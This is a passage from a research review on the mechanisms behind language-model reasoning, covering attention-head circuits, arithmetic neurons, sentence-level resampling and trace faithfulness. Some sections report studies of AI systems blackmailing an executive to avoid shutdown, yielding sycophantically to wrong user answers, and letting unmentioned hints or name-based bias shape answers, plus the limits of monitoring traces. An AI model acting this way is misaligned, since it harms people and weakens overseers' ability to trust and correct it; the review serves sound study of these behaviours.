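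Wang and colleagues trained a separate probe on each head's output to find where the model resolves the conflict. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probes that best predicted the outcome were on heads in layers 12 to 16 of 32. These results are correlational, and recalling a memorised answer is a different process from finding an entry in the prompt. No published study appears to have shown that the same heads carry out reasoning steps and search the prompt, or that one use interferes with the other.

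An experiment that changed only the text before the lookup could distinguish between the explanations. A researcher would always put the question after the dictionary and supply the same number and prefix at the lookup. Before the lookup, the model would have its real trace, the trace with its numbers replaced, unrelated text of the same length, or nothing. If the model did badly even with nothing there, reasoning would not be the cause. If unrelated text did as much harm as the trace, the cause would be length or distance. If only the real trace did harm, the cause would be its content.

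The researcher could then block attention from the lookup position to the trace, without changing any token's position. If accuracy recovered, this would directly support the distractor hypothesis. If accuracy stayed low, the researcher could patch in the retrieval heads' queries from the run with nothing in between, which would show whether reasoning had corrupted the queries. Attention measurements would need to include recent text. The score that Lin and colleagues use for reasoning tasks excludes nearby tokens, so it would not capture attention diverted to what the model had just written.

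## Circuits that carry out single reasoning steps

After a model finds the relevant text, it still has to draw a conclusion from it. Researchers have traced how models do this for short deductions, sums and series of swaps. In these tasks, researchers can change one fact or number and know exactly how the right answer should change.

### The decisions inside a deduction

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, studied written deductions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. Each prompt contains worked examples followed by a new problem with 8 to 18 facts and rules. A smaller problem of the same kind would be:

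- Facts: A and K are true.
- Rule 1: if A, then D.
- Rule 2: if D and K, then E.
- Rule 3: if B, then C.
- Question: is E true?

The model writes each step in a fixed notation that lists the facts used, the rule number and the new fact. It first applies rule 1 to A to get D, then applies rule 2 to D and K to get E.

The model predicts most tokens in such a deduction with near certainty. The researchers called a token uncertain if its probability was below 0.8, and most uncertain tokens occurred at three decisions. The table shows these decisions for the second step of the example, along with the layers that contain Llama's main decision heads.

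| Next token | Decision | What the model has to check | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | which fact to use | D is true and appears in a rule's condition | 18 and 30 |
| K | whether to add another fact | rule 2 needs K as well as D | 19 |
| 2 | which rule to apply | D and K satisfy rule 2 | 17 and 28 |
| E | none | rule 2 concludes E | not studied |

The model also has to explore the rules in the same order as the worked examples, and the researchers looked for heads that do this too.

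To find the heads behind a decision, they made pairs of prompts that require different choices. For the choice of rule, they might change "if A, then D" to "if Z, then D", so that rule 1 no longer applies. They then patched one head's output from the original prompt into the altered one and measured how much the probability of the original choice rose. They called a head a reading head if restoring its output at the altered rule or fact had a large effect, and a decision head if restoring it at the token just before the decision did.

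In all four models, reading heads were concentrated in earlier layers than decision heads. The choice of rule depended on very few heads. One head in Llama raised the probability of the original rule by over 30 percentage points on average, and the best heads in the Qwen models raised it by over 12. However, in the paper's example of this test, the fact just before the rule number also differs between the two prompts, so a head that seems to select the rule might only be passing on that fact.

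### Tracing information from one head to another

To test whether a decision head depends on a reading head, Nguyen and colleagues used path patching, which has three steps:

1. Run the original prompt, but give the reading head its output from the altered prompt. Record the decision head's resulting output.
2. Run the original prompt again and replace only the decision head's output with the recorded one.
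3. Measure the change in the probability of the right token.

In Llama, important paths for matching a rule's condition led from head 12 in layer 11 and head 3 in layer 12 to head 12 in layer 19. In the example, the two earlier heads would carry the condition of rule 2, and the later head would help the model add K. Path patching shows that one head's output depends on another's, but the information may pass through other heads in between.

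Several heads take part in more than one decision. Three of Llama's reading heads carry information about facts, rules and rule conditions. In the Qwen models, the shared heads are mainly decision heads.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a sequence through the layers in which the model matches conditions before it selects facts and rules. This is not the order in which the model makes the decisions, because it makes them at different tokens and runs through all its layers for each token. For example, it writes the first fact before it decides whether to add a second.

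Ablation shows that the heads are necessary. For each of the three decisions, the researchers zeroed the top five reading heads and the top five decision heads (eight of each in Phi-4), about 3% of all heads. The share of correct steps fell to nearly zero in every model, while zeroing a random 3% of heads did much less harm. On two established logic benchmarks, Phi-4's accuracy fell to 44.6% on the one with two possible answers and 29.2% on the one with three, no better than guessing. The models still followed the notation but used it to write wrong steps, so the errors were not just a formatting problem.

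Zeroing all of the heads also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, much more than zeroing random heads did. Bick and colleagues showed that MMLU performance depends heavily on finding the right option in the prompt, so some of these heads may do general lookup.

### Logic without a written trace

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer logic problems immediately. The problems covered 11 rules of logic and took one or two steps. In a typical prompt, A is true, B is false, C is defined as "not A or not B", and the model must give the value of C.

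Ablating the facts mattered most in early layers, ablating the logical expression in middle layers, and ablating the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the facts came after the expression, so it does not simply follow the prompt's layout. Activation patching showed that information collects at the last token of each part, such as the word "true" at the end of a fact. Late layers relied more on the original truth values when the rules were harder, and the size of this effect had an average correlation of 0.45 with difficulty.

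The researchers sorted heads into three roles by their attention patterns. Splitting heads attend to the commas between parts of the prompt, transmission heads carry information to the end of a part, and fact-retrieval heads attend back to the truth values. The table shows how ablation changed Qwen3-14B's probability for the right answer minus its probability for the wrong one, on prompts that put the facts first.

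| Ablated heads | 8 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|
| fact-retrieval | −0.24 | −0.74 |
| transmission | −0.34 | −0.72 |
| splitting | −0.09 | −0.39 |
| random heads with none of these roles | +0.02 | +0.04 |

The roles were much less distinct in the other two model families. In Llama, ablating eight heads of any role did about as much damage as ablating 64, and in Mistral, ablating even random heads did damage. Both models answered only 60% to 67% of these true-or-false questions correctly. Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of prompts that a model got right, but with accuracy this low, some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

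An earlier study, by Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, examined the moment just before a model starts to write a proof. One problem states that A or B implies C and that D implies E, gives the truth values of A, B and D, and asks about C. The proof has to begin with the relevant fact, so the model must find both the rule and the fact before it writes anything. In Gemma-2-9B, four groups of heads do this:

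1. Rule-locating heads attend from the C in the question to the matching rule. One of them puts over 85% of its attention on the rule's conclusion.
2. Mover heads carry this information to the last token.
3. Fact-processing heads attend to the relevant fact, in one case with about 60% of their attention to the new problem.
4. Decision heads attend to the variable that should begin the proof, in one case with about 80%.

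With 13 such heads working normally and all other heads set to their outputs for a different question, the model kept 94% of its preference for the right variable. Leaving out any one of the groups eliminated most or all of that preference.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the model reasons lazily, doing most of its reasoning only after it has read the question. Their main test could not have detected earlier reasoning, because it changes only the variable in the question, and later text cannot affect the model's states at earlier tokens. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model's states at the end of the expression already carried information about the answer before the question appeared. Chen and colleagues' prompts also left fewer possibilities open, so a model could usefully start reasoning earlier.

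### Arithmetic by many small rules

In arithmetic, attention heads mainly deliver the numbers, and the feed-forward blocks do most of the calculation. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how little communication between tokens Llama-3-8B needs to add three numbers. They let the last token collect the numbers in only two middle layers, and removed information about the particular sum from other exchanges between tokens. Of the problems it had solved before, the model still solved 99.5% of these sums and 71% of two-number multiplications.

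Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the feed-forward neurons at the last token of arithmetic prompts. Each neuron responds to some pattern and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its response. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic. For "226 − 68 =", one of these neurons responds when the result lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely.

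No single neuron of this kind can pick out 158, but several together can. The next table combines this neuron with two invented ones, and each adds one point to the answers it promotes.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 152 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules about the numbers or the result. Ablating all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on sums that fit the rule from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other sums fell less. When the model made mistakes, the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker than when it answered correctly, though there was no shortage of neurons for the sum.

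This is good evidence that these models do not add column by column, as people do on paper. It is weaker evidence that they lack a systematic method, because rules about ranges and remainders can together determine an answer exactly. Llama-3 represents every number below 1,000 as a single token, so a model that splits numbers into digits may add differently. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that other researchers have found digit-by-digit pathways, and that no single account yet covers all the findings.

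Models seem to use the same neurons for arithmetic in different formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared equations, word problems and Python code in three Llama models. For problems that a model solved as code or a word problem but failed as an equation, they copied the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. However, many of these neurons carry information about the result, so the copy may simply have supplied the answer, and the experiment does not establish why the model had failed.

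### Heads behind a worked solution

A written solution to a word problem combines such calculations with ordinary language. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 32 short word problems. They ran each problem twice, once with a worked example and once with an example that gave only the answer.

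Ordinary activation patching compares matching positions in two runs, but many tokens in a written solution have no counterpart in a direct answer. So the researchers took each head's output at every token of the written solution and inserted these outputs, one at a time, just after "The answer is" in the run where the model answered directly. They averaged the effects by part of speech, such as nouns and numbers, and selected the three best heads for each. No single head made much difference, but inserting the outputs of all the selected heads together moved the model's prediction towards the one it made after a written solution. Outputs from another problem had a weaker effect, and random values did not reproduce the effect.

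The next table shows how many of the 32 problems the model solved when the researchers zeroed different sets of heads.

| Zeroed heads | Bare equation | Direct answer | Written solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| selected with outputs from the same problem | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| selected with outputs from another problem | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| selected with random values | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| chosen at random | 11 | 5 | 12 |

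The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones. But removing heads selected with random values did almost as much damage, and on written solutions the two sets differ by only four problems. The method may therefore partly pick out heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Dura and colleagues also warn against calling the result a pure reasoning circuit. Without the selected heads, the model failed to reach the phrase that introduces the answer, mixed material from the example into the new problem, or corrupted numbers.

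### Following a series of swaps

Some steps update a changing state, such as the order of a set of objects. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, to give the order of three or five objects after each of up to 100 rearrangements. The trained models seem to combine neighbouring rearrangements first, rather than apply one per layer, which would soon use up the layers.

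Suppose the objects start as ABC, and the model reads four swaps: places 1 and 2, places 2 and 3, places 1 and 2, and places 1 and 3. Applied one by one, they give BAC, BCA, CBA and ABC. They can also be combined in pairs:

| Swaps | Combined effect |
|---|---|
| first and second | the first object moves to the end |
| third and fourth | the last object moves to the front |
| all four | nothing changes |

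To combine four rearrangements, one layer can work out both pairs in parallel, and the next can combine the two results. The number of rearrangements covered doubles with each layer, so seven layers could in principle handle 100.

Other models learned a variant that starts with parity, which is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Three objects that start in the order ABC can only be in the order ABC, BCA or CAB after an even number of swaps, so parity rules out half the possible orders. Early heads in these models attend to the rearrangements that change parity, and later layers combine rearrangements to determine which of the remaining orders is correct.

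Patching and probing both produced the patterns that Li and colleagues had predicted for these two mechanisms, and neither showed any sign of step-by-step simulation. The researchers stress that a matching pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence for a mechanism. Even the order of the training data could change which mechanism a model learned. Models that combined rearrangements without using parity were generally more accurate on longer sequences, but accuracy in both groups fell steeply beyond roughly the training length.

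A model that writes out the full order after each swap has to apply only one rearrangement per step. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) replaces one written state in such a trace with a wrong one and reports that larger models follow their written steps more than smaller ones do. Li and colleagues' models, by contrast, had to track the order internally and were trained specifically on the task. These findings do not establish whether a reasoning model uses either mechanism to follow a story or count items in a trace.

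### How far the circuits agree

The studies of logic all find that models collect the relevant facts or rules before later heads settle the answer, but they agree less on which heads do this. Hong and colleagues describe the mechanisms in Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-7B as analogous but not identical. Gemma-2-27B, which they tested on a fuller version of the task, has extra heads for "and" and "or", and more of its fact-processing heads affect the output directly. Three-layer models that they trained only on the task mixed the stages together. Nguyen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but neither group compared its heads with the other's.

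Most of this evidence comes from ordinary models. The Qwen3 models can write long reasoning traces, but Chen and colleagues made them answer immediately, and Nguyen and colleagues gave them a fixed notation to imitate. Dura and colleagues exclude the traces of specialised reasoning models. So none of these circuits was found in a trace that a reasoning model wrote in its own way, with false starts and corrections. Reasoning training may also add or strengthen heads that these experiments would miss.

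The deduction heads may also be partly copying from the prompt. In Nguyen and colleagues' notation, every fact and rule number that the model writes already appears in the prompt, so each decision ends in something close to a lookup. Researchers could measure how many of the deduction heads are also retrieval heads in the same model. They could also ablate the deduction heads while the model copies a finished proof in the same notation. If the model could still copy the proof but could no longer write a new one, that would be much better evidence that the heads carry out the deduction.

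## Which earlier reasoning steps influence later ones

The circuits in the last section were found using short problems with a fixed form. Tracing every attention head at every token of a long reasoning trace would be impractical, so *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) instead examines which whole sentences change what comes after them. The paper calls the most influential sentences thought anchors.

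The researchers studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, because a sentence can't change an outcome that is already certain. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The researchers analysed each trace up to the point where over 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Another language model sorted the sentences by type. Of these sentences, 33% were calculations, 20% recalled facts, 16% made plans, and 14% expressed uncertainty, a category that includes backtracking.

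### Resampling from a sentence

The simplest way to measure a sentence's effect is to stop the model before and after the sentence, have it answer each time, and compare the answers. By this measure, calculations matter most. But a plan may not lead to the right answer until 30 sentences later, and this method misses that delayed effect.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish:

1. They keep the text before the sentence and generate 100 continuations, each of which starts with a new sentence in its place.
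2. They keep the text up to and including the original sentence and generate another 100.
3. From the first set, they discard continuations whose new sentence means much the same as the original.
4. They compare the final answers in the two sets.

With p for the share of continuations that end in answer a, the sentence's importance is

importance = Σₐ p_without(a) · ln(p_without(a) / p_with(a))

Suppose 40% of continuations end in "19" and 60% in "20" without the sentence, compared with 80% and 20% with it. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. It would be zero if the percentages were the same with and without the sentence.

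By this measure, steps that plan or express uncertainty influence later steps more than steps that calculate or recall facts. Once the model has chosen a plan, it usually carries out the calculation regardless of how it words the next sentence.

In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model starts by multiplying five by four, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. Between sentences 6 and 12, the share of continuations that reach the right answer falls steadily. It rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal first. The model then calculates that the number is 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so needs 19 binary digits. It identifies the conflict with 20,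 repeats the calculation and suggests leading zeros as the explanation. Forcing the model to answer immediately at sentence 13 does not reveal that sentence's importance.

### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for attention heads that pick out important sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They scored the head by the kurtosis of these values, which measures how far a few extreme values stand out:

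kurtosis = average of ((x − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

A head that gives one sentence in 100 extra attention and treats the rest equally has a kurtosis of about 98, compared with 1 for a head that gives half the sentences a high amount of attention and half a low amount. The heads with the highest kurtosis are called receiver heads. Unlike retrieval heads, they don't have to copy anything.

Heads' kurtosis scores on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the other half, so some heads consistently concentrate their attention on a few sentences. The 16 heads with the highest scores tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But the correlation among randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads. A sentence's position also affects its attention score, since later sentences compete with more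 earlier ones for attention.

Ablation gave modest support for the idea that receiver heads play a special role. The intact model solved 64% of a separate set of problems, and ablating 128 of its 1,920 heads made no significant difference. Ablating 512 receiver heads reduced accuracy to 28%, while ablating 512 other heads, matched by layer as far as possible, reduced it to 37%. The difference is statistically significant, but removing a quarter of any model's heads does a lot of general damage, and the test doesn't show that receiver heads matter because of the sentences they attend to.

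Receiver heads attended most to sentences that involved planning, uncertainty or self-checking. But resampling the self-checking sentences had little effect on the answer. This fits a finding cited by Hu and colleagues that reflection during reasoning mostly confirms an answer and rarely changes it.

### Blocking attention to a sentence

For the third measure, the researchers stop all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head, and record how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. This blocking aims to capture only the sentence's direct effect, whereas resampling captures its total effect, including effects that pass through the sentences in between. However, blocking puts the model in a condition it never encountered in training.

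In the 66666 trace, blocking sentence 12, which expresses doubt about the answer 20, strongly affected sentence 43, which states the new answer, and sentence 66, which explains the difference. Blocking sentence 32, which completes the decimal conversion, affected the later decision to check the conversion and the confirmation that it was right.

Across all the traces, however, the three measures agree only weakly:

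| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| blocking and resampling, all sentence pairs | 0.20 |
| blocking and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |
| receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| receiver-head attention and blocking | 0.19 |

The correlations were positive in nearly every trace, so they are probably not due to chance. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling is noisy and the measures capture different kinds of influence. But a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in rankings, so a sentence that ranks high on one measure may well rank low on another. The close agreement in the 66666 trace therefore doesn't reliably predict how well the methods would agree on a new trace.

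### Replications and later resampling studies

Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling on R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the same problems. Planning and uncertainty sentences again mattered more than calculation sentences, and receiver heads favoured the same types of sentence. In the Qwen model, receiver heads gave the most-favoured sentences 1.8 times as much attention as in the base model, but there was no such difference in Llama. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the receiver-head method to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and also found many planning and self-reflective sentences among the anchors. This is further evidence for the attention pattern, but not for its effect on answers.

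A larger resampling study gave a more mixed result. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) treated each paragraph of a response as a step and estimated how much it changed the probability of the model's eventual answer. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that the change exceeded 10 percentage points. In Qwen3-1.7B, only about 2% of steps qualified with the reasoning mode off, and fewer with it on. With reasoning on, uncertainty and calculation steps were most often consequential in correct responses. This replicates the importance of uncertainty but not the low ranking of calculation. A small model may make more calculation errors, so its calculations could affect the answer more often.

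Du and colleagues also criticise the earlier measure because it shows that the answers changed, but not whether they moved towards the model's final answer. It is also unreliable where the model almost always writes the same sentence, because there are few different replacements to compare.

Another difficulty is that a model may write a removed idea again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. They tested four larger reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a company's AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. From each model, they used 20 traces that ended in blackmail.

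All types of sentence seemed about equally important under the original measure. When the researchers kept a sentence's idea out of the reasoning completely, planning sentences mattered more, while sentences about self-preservation, which were the easiest to remove, had almost no effect on the decision. Macar and colleagues caution that self-preservation may still influence the model internally, because they tested only the text.

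In the same study, handwritten sentences inserted into the reasoning trace to discourage blackmail had little effect, while sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced at that point sometimes eliminated it. Experiments that edit a trace by hand may therefore understate how much its content matters.

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) used resampling to find where models give in to a user's wrong answer. When R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave in, 87% of its traces had at least one sentence that changed accuracy by 50 points or more, compared with 13% of correct traces. Duszenko concludes that correct reasoning is spread over more steps, but part of the contrast may come from the choice of questions. The model usually answered these questions correctly without pressure, and if accuracy starts at 80%, no single sentence can raise it by 50 points unless it has first fallen.

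### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

In the 66666 trace, changing one step changes the answer. Much of a typical trace seems to affect the answer less. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the trace ends, and that later steps leave its probability unchanged. Stopping at that step shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

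Even before that point, many steps are redundant. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, cut each trace at the point where the model could first answer reliably, then deleted as many remaining steps as they could. In five reasoning models, 18% to 31% of these steps were enough on average. Deleting steps in random order left only slightly more, 22% to 33%, which suggests that many different subsets would be enough.

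This result is compatible with planning being important. Once the model has carried out a plan, deleting the sentence that proposed it leaves the results in place. Deletion tests which text the model needs in order to answer. To test which text determined the path the model took, researchers use resampling.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) looks for internal evidence that models use the content of their reasoning traces. It measures attention from the final answer to the trace in three models, then shuffles the trace's sentences and measures again. If a model attends to the trace only because of its position, shuffling should make little difference. The table shows the gap in attention between real and shuffled traces, in percentage points, with 50 examples per task.

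| Task | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment of reviews | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| science questions | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| common sense | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| school mathematics | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| medical questions | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Basu and Chakraborty count gaps of at least 7 points as evidence that a model processes the meaning of its steps. They conclude that R1-Distill does this most. But that conclusion depends on the sentiment task alone, since the average gap is about 10 points in both larger models. Both differ more clearly from the smallest model, whose average gap is about 3 points.

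The gap is also a poor measure of whether the steps matter. Qwen3-0.6B had no gap in mathematics, yet Basu and Chakraborty report that removing a single step changed its answer 55% of the time. In a larger R1-Distill model, removing a step changed 91% of mathematics answers and 40% of sentiment answers, whereas the 7-billion-parameter model's gaps would suggest the opposite order. This may be partly because the test records attention only at the final answer, while a calculation can affect that answer much earlier, by supplying a number that the model uses in the next line.

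Removing one step at a time can also understate how much a model relies on its written reasoning. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the mathematics problems with written steps and 2% without them, but removing any single step changed the answer only about 1% of the time.

Du and colleagues estimated how likely Qwen3-1.7B was to reach the right answer from each step of its response by letting it write the rest of its reasoning. The right answer was more likely than not at every step in 24% of responses with reasoning mode off and 61% with it on. They conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began its response. But the result shows only that the model would probably reach the right answer if it kept writing, so it is weak evidence that the model could do so without the written reasoning.

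### Influences that traces leave out

A reasoning trace can affect the answer without mentioning what shaped the trace. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each took a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the beginning of each trace into a prompt with no hint and let the model continue.

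The model gave the hinted answer more often when the researchers moved more of the trace. Some increase was inevitable because they had chosen traces that ended in that answer, but the increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seems to have affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall. Across these experiments, the word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

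In the same study, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the name, which suggested a different ethnicity and gender. Traces almost never mention the names' influence. Differences in which other points the traces raised accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision, but this estimate is correlational, and the link was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

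Hidden influences can work through the written reasoning, but a strong cue can largely bypass it. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge 100 everyday moral disputes. Without a cue, 58% of responses contained at least one consequential step. With a cue towards one verdict, the model gave that verdict 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses contained a consequential step.

### What people can learn from reading a trace

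People who oversee a model by reading its traces need to know which steps drove its behaviour, but they seem to be bad at identifying them. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people traces for easy mathematics problems. For each marked sentence, participants chose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

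The test may exaggerate the problem, because it counts changes that hardly matter. In one example, the correct answer was the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model remarked on what to work out first instead of stating a sprint's length. A reader could miss this link and still understand the solution.

Language models that read reasoning traces also struggle to identify which steps affect the answer. Du and colleagues trained models to find consequential steps, then checked the 0.5% of steps that each model rated most important. In responses with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of these steps were consequential, compared with 8% to 16% in responses with right answers. Such monitors may therefore be better at spotting where reasoning goes wrong than at explaining why it succeeds.

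Reasoning models' internal states seem to hold more information about which steps matter than their text does. Probes that Nikankin and colleagues trained on these states separated important steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, compared with at most 60% for a language model that read the text. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the language model was not trained on the task and the labels came partly from the reasoning models' own gradients.

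*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reasoning step can be causally important without explaining the model's computation. The paper compares a model to someone who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The board has to hold whatever the person needs to continue, but not the work behind each word. The Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, are a mathematical example. A program can calculate the next number, 42, from these five, but the list doesn't show the formula. The program could also add 10 to every number it stores and subtract it again when reading. Anyone who took the stored list literally would then be misled. Traces can still be useful for oversight despite these limits.

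The KV cache does not change this argument, because the model can recompute the whole cache from the text. Apart from random sampling, the text therefore determines what the model does next, but a reader may not know how the model interprets the text.

For oversight, a stated intention to deceive is a good reason to investigate, but its absence from a trace is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A stated motive also needs testing before anyone treats it as the cause, as the self-preservation sentences show. Resampling can test this, but it takes a lot of compute. For an average trace in *Thought Anchors*, generating 100 continuations from each of 144 sentences takes about 30 million tokens. The number of tokens grows with the square of the trace's length, so the same analysis of a 100,000-token trace would take about 17 billion.

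## How representations of the problem change over a long trace

A word that occurs hundreds of times in a trace has a slightly different vector each time, because attention adds information from the preceding text. These vectors can track progress through a list, as the counter states described earlier seem to. Over thousands of tokens, they can also come to represent a new meaning specific to the problem.

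### Learning a new meaning from context

The method for studying this comes from *ICLR* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a paper on ordinary language models. The researchers placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid and took a random walk across it to produce a list in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only this list. At successive points in the list, they averaged the model's vectors for each word over the last 50 tokens. With enough text, the averages in the later layers formed a grid.

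They measured the change with the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours on the grid have similar vectors. With h for a word's average vector:

energy = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over all pairs of neighbours i and j

If three words in a row have the one-number vectors 0, 5 and 1, the energy is (5 − 0)² + (1 − 5)² = 41. If the vectors change to 0, 1 and 2, the energy falls to 2. Identical vectors would give an energy of zero, so the researchers also checked that the words' vectors stayed distinct. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming a valid next word.

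A word's usual meaning can persist in the model's representations even when the context gives it a new one. When researchers arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two directions in which the days' vectors varied most still showed the normal order of the week. The scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth directions, but the model still learned to follow it.

Researchers disagree about whether the new arrangement of vectors produces the right answers. A 2026 reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, points out that induction heads can solve the task by copying, because whatever followed a word earlier in the walk is always one of its neighbours. Ablating these heads substantially lowered accuracy. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two different graphs and found both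 structures in the model's states at once. Patching late layers almost completely transferred the preference for one graph from one run to another. They conclude that the model uses copying and an inferred structure in parallel.

Even a clear internal map may be of little use for other tasks. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. The models reliably continued a walk when it was part of their own response. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message, although the map was at least as clear. An induction circuit would fail in the same way, because a few formatting tokens separate the walk's last word from the position where the model has to answer.

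In a second task, the models saw examples of a rule, such as "move two places down the grid", and had to apply it to a new word. They answered about 40% correctly on the small grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, reasoning models from 2025, did better when the words lay on a line but failed almost completely on grids.

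### Block-stacking puzzles with misleading names

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, applied the method to reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, working on puzzles that involve rearranging four blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. In the "mystery" version, unrelated words replace the names of the actions and conditions, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and "put down" becomes "succumb". The prompt still gives all the rules, but the model has to work out from them what each word means.

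QwQ solved 96% of 300 ordinary puzzles, with traces averaging 3,633 tokens. With the first set of replacement names, it solved 35%, and its traces averaged 16,186 tokens. Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size without reasoning training, fell from 21% to zero. However, two R1-Distill models that had reasoning training solved only 8% and 10%, while GPT-4.1 solved 18% without it.

The choice of words made a large difference:

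| Names for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | QwQ-32B's accuracy |
|---|---|
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that words from one coherent subject are harder to detach from their usual meanings. The gardening words fit this idea, but the cooking words do not, and made-up words, which have no usual meaning, gave only a middling result. Accuracy was 65% with random strings of letters, but there the model recognised the original puzzle and translated the names back, so the researchers left this naming out of their analysis.

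### How the vectors converge

To get a vector for "attack" at a given point in the trace, the researchers find every occurrence of the word in the preceding 100 tokens (200 according to the paper's appendix). They average the residual stream over the word's tokens and the token before it, and then over a batch of 40 traces. They repeat this every 200 tokens. Much of the resulting vector reflects what all the actions in a naming have in common, so they subtract the average:

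centred vector = action's vector − average vector of all actions in the same naming

Averaging an action's centred vectors over all namings gives a cross-naming vector. The average should cancel what is specific to each word and keep the role that "attack", "whisper" and "plant" share as names for "pick up".

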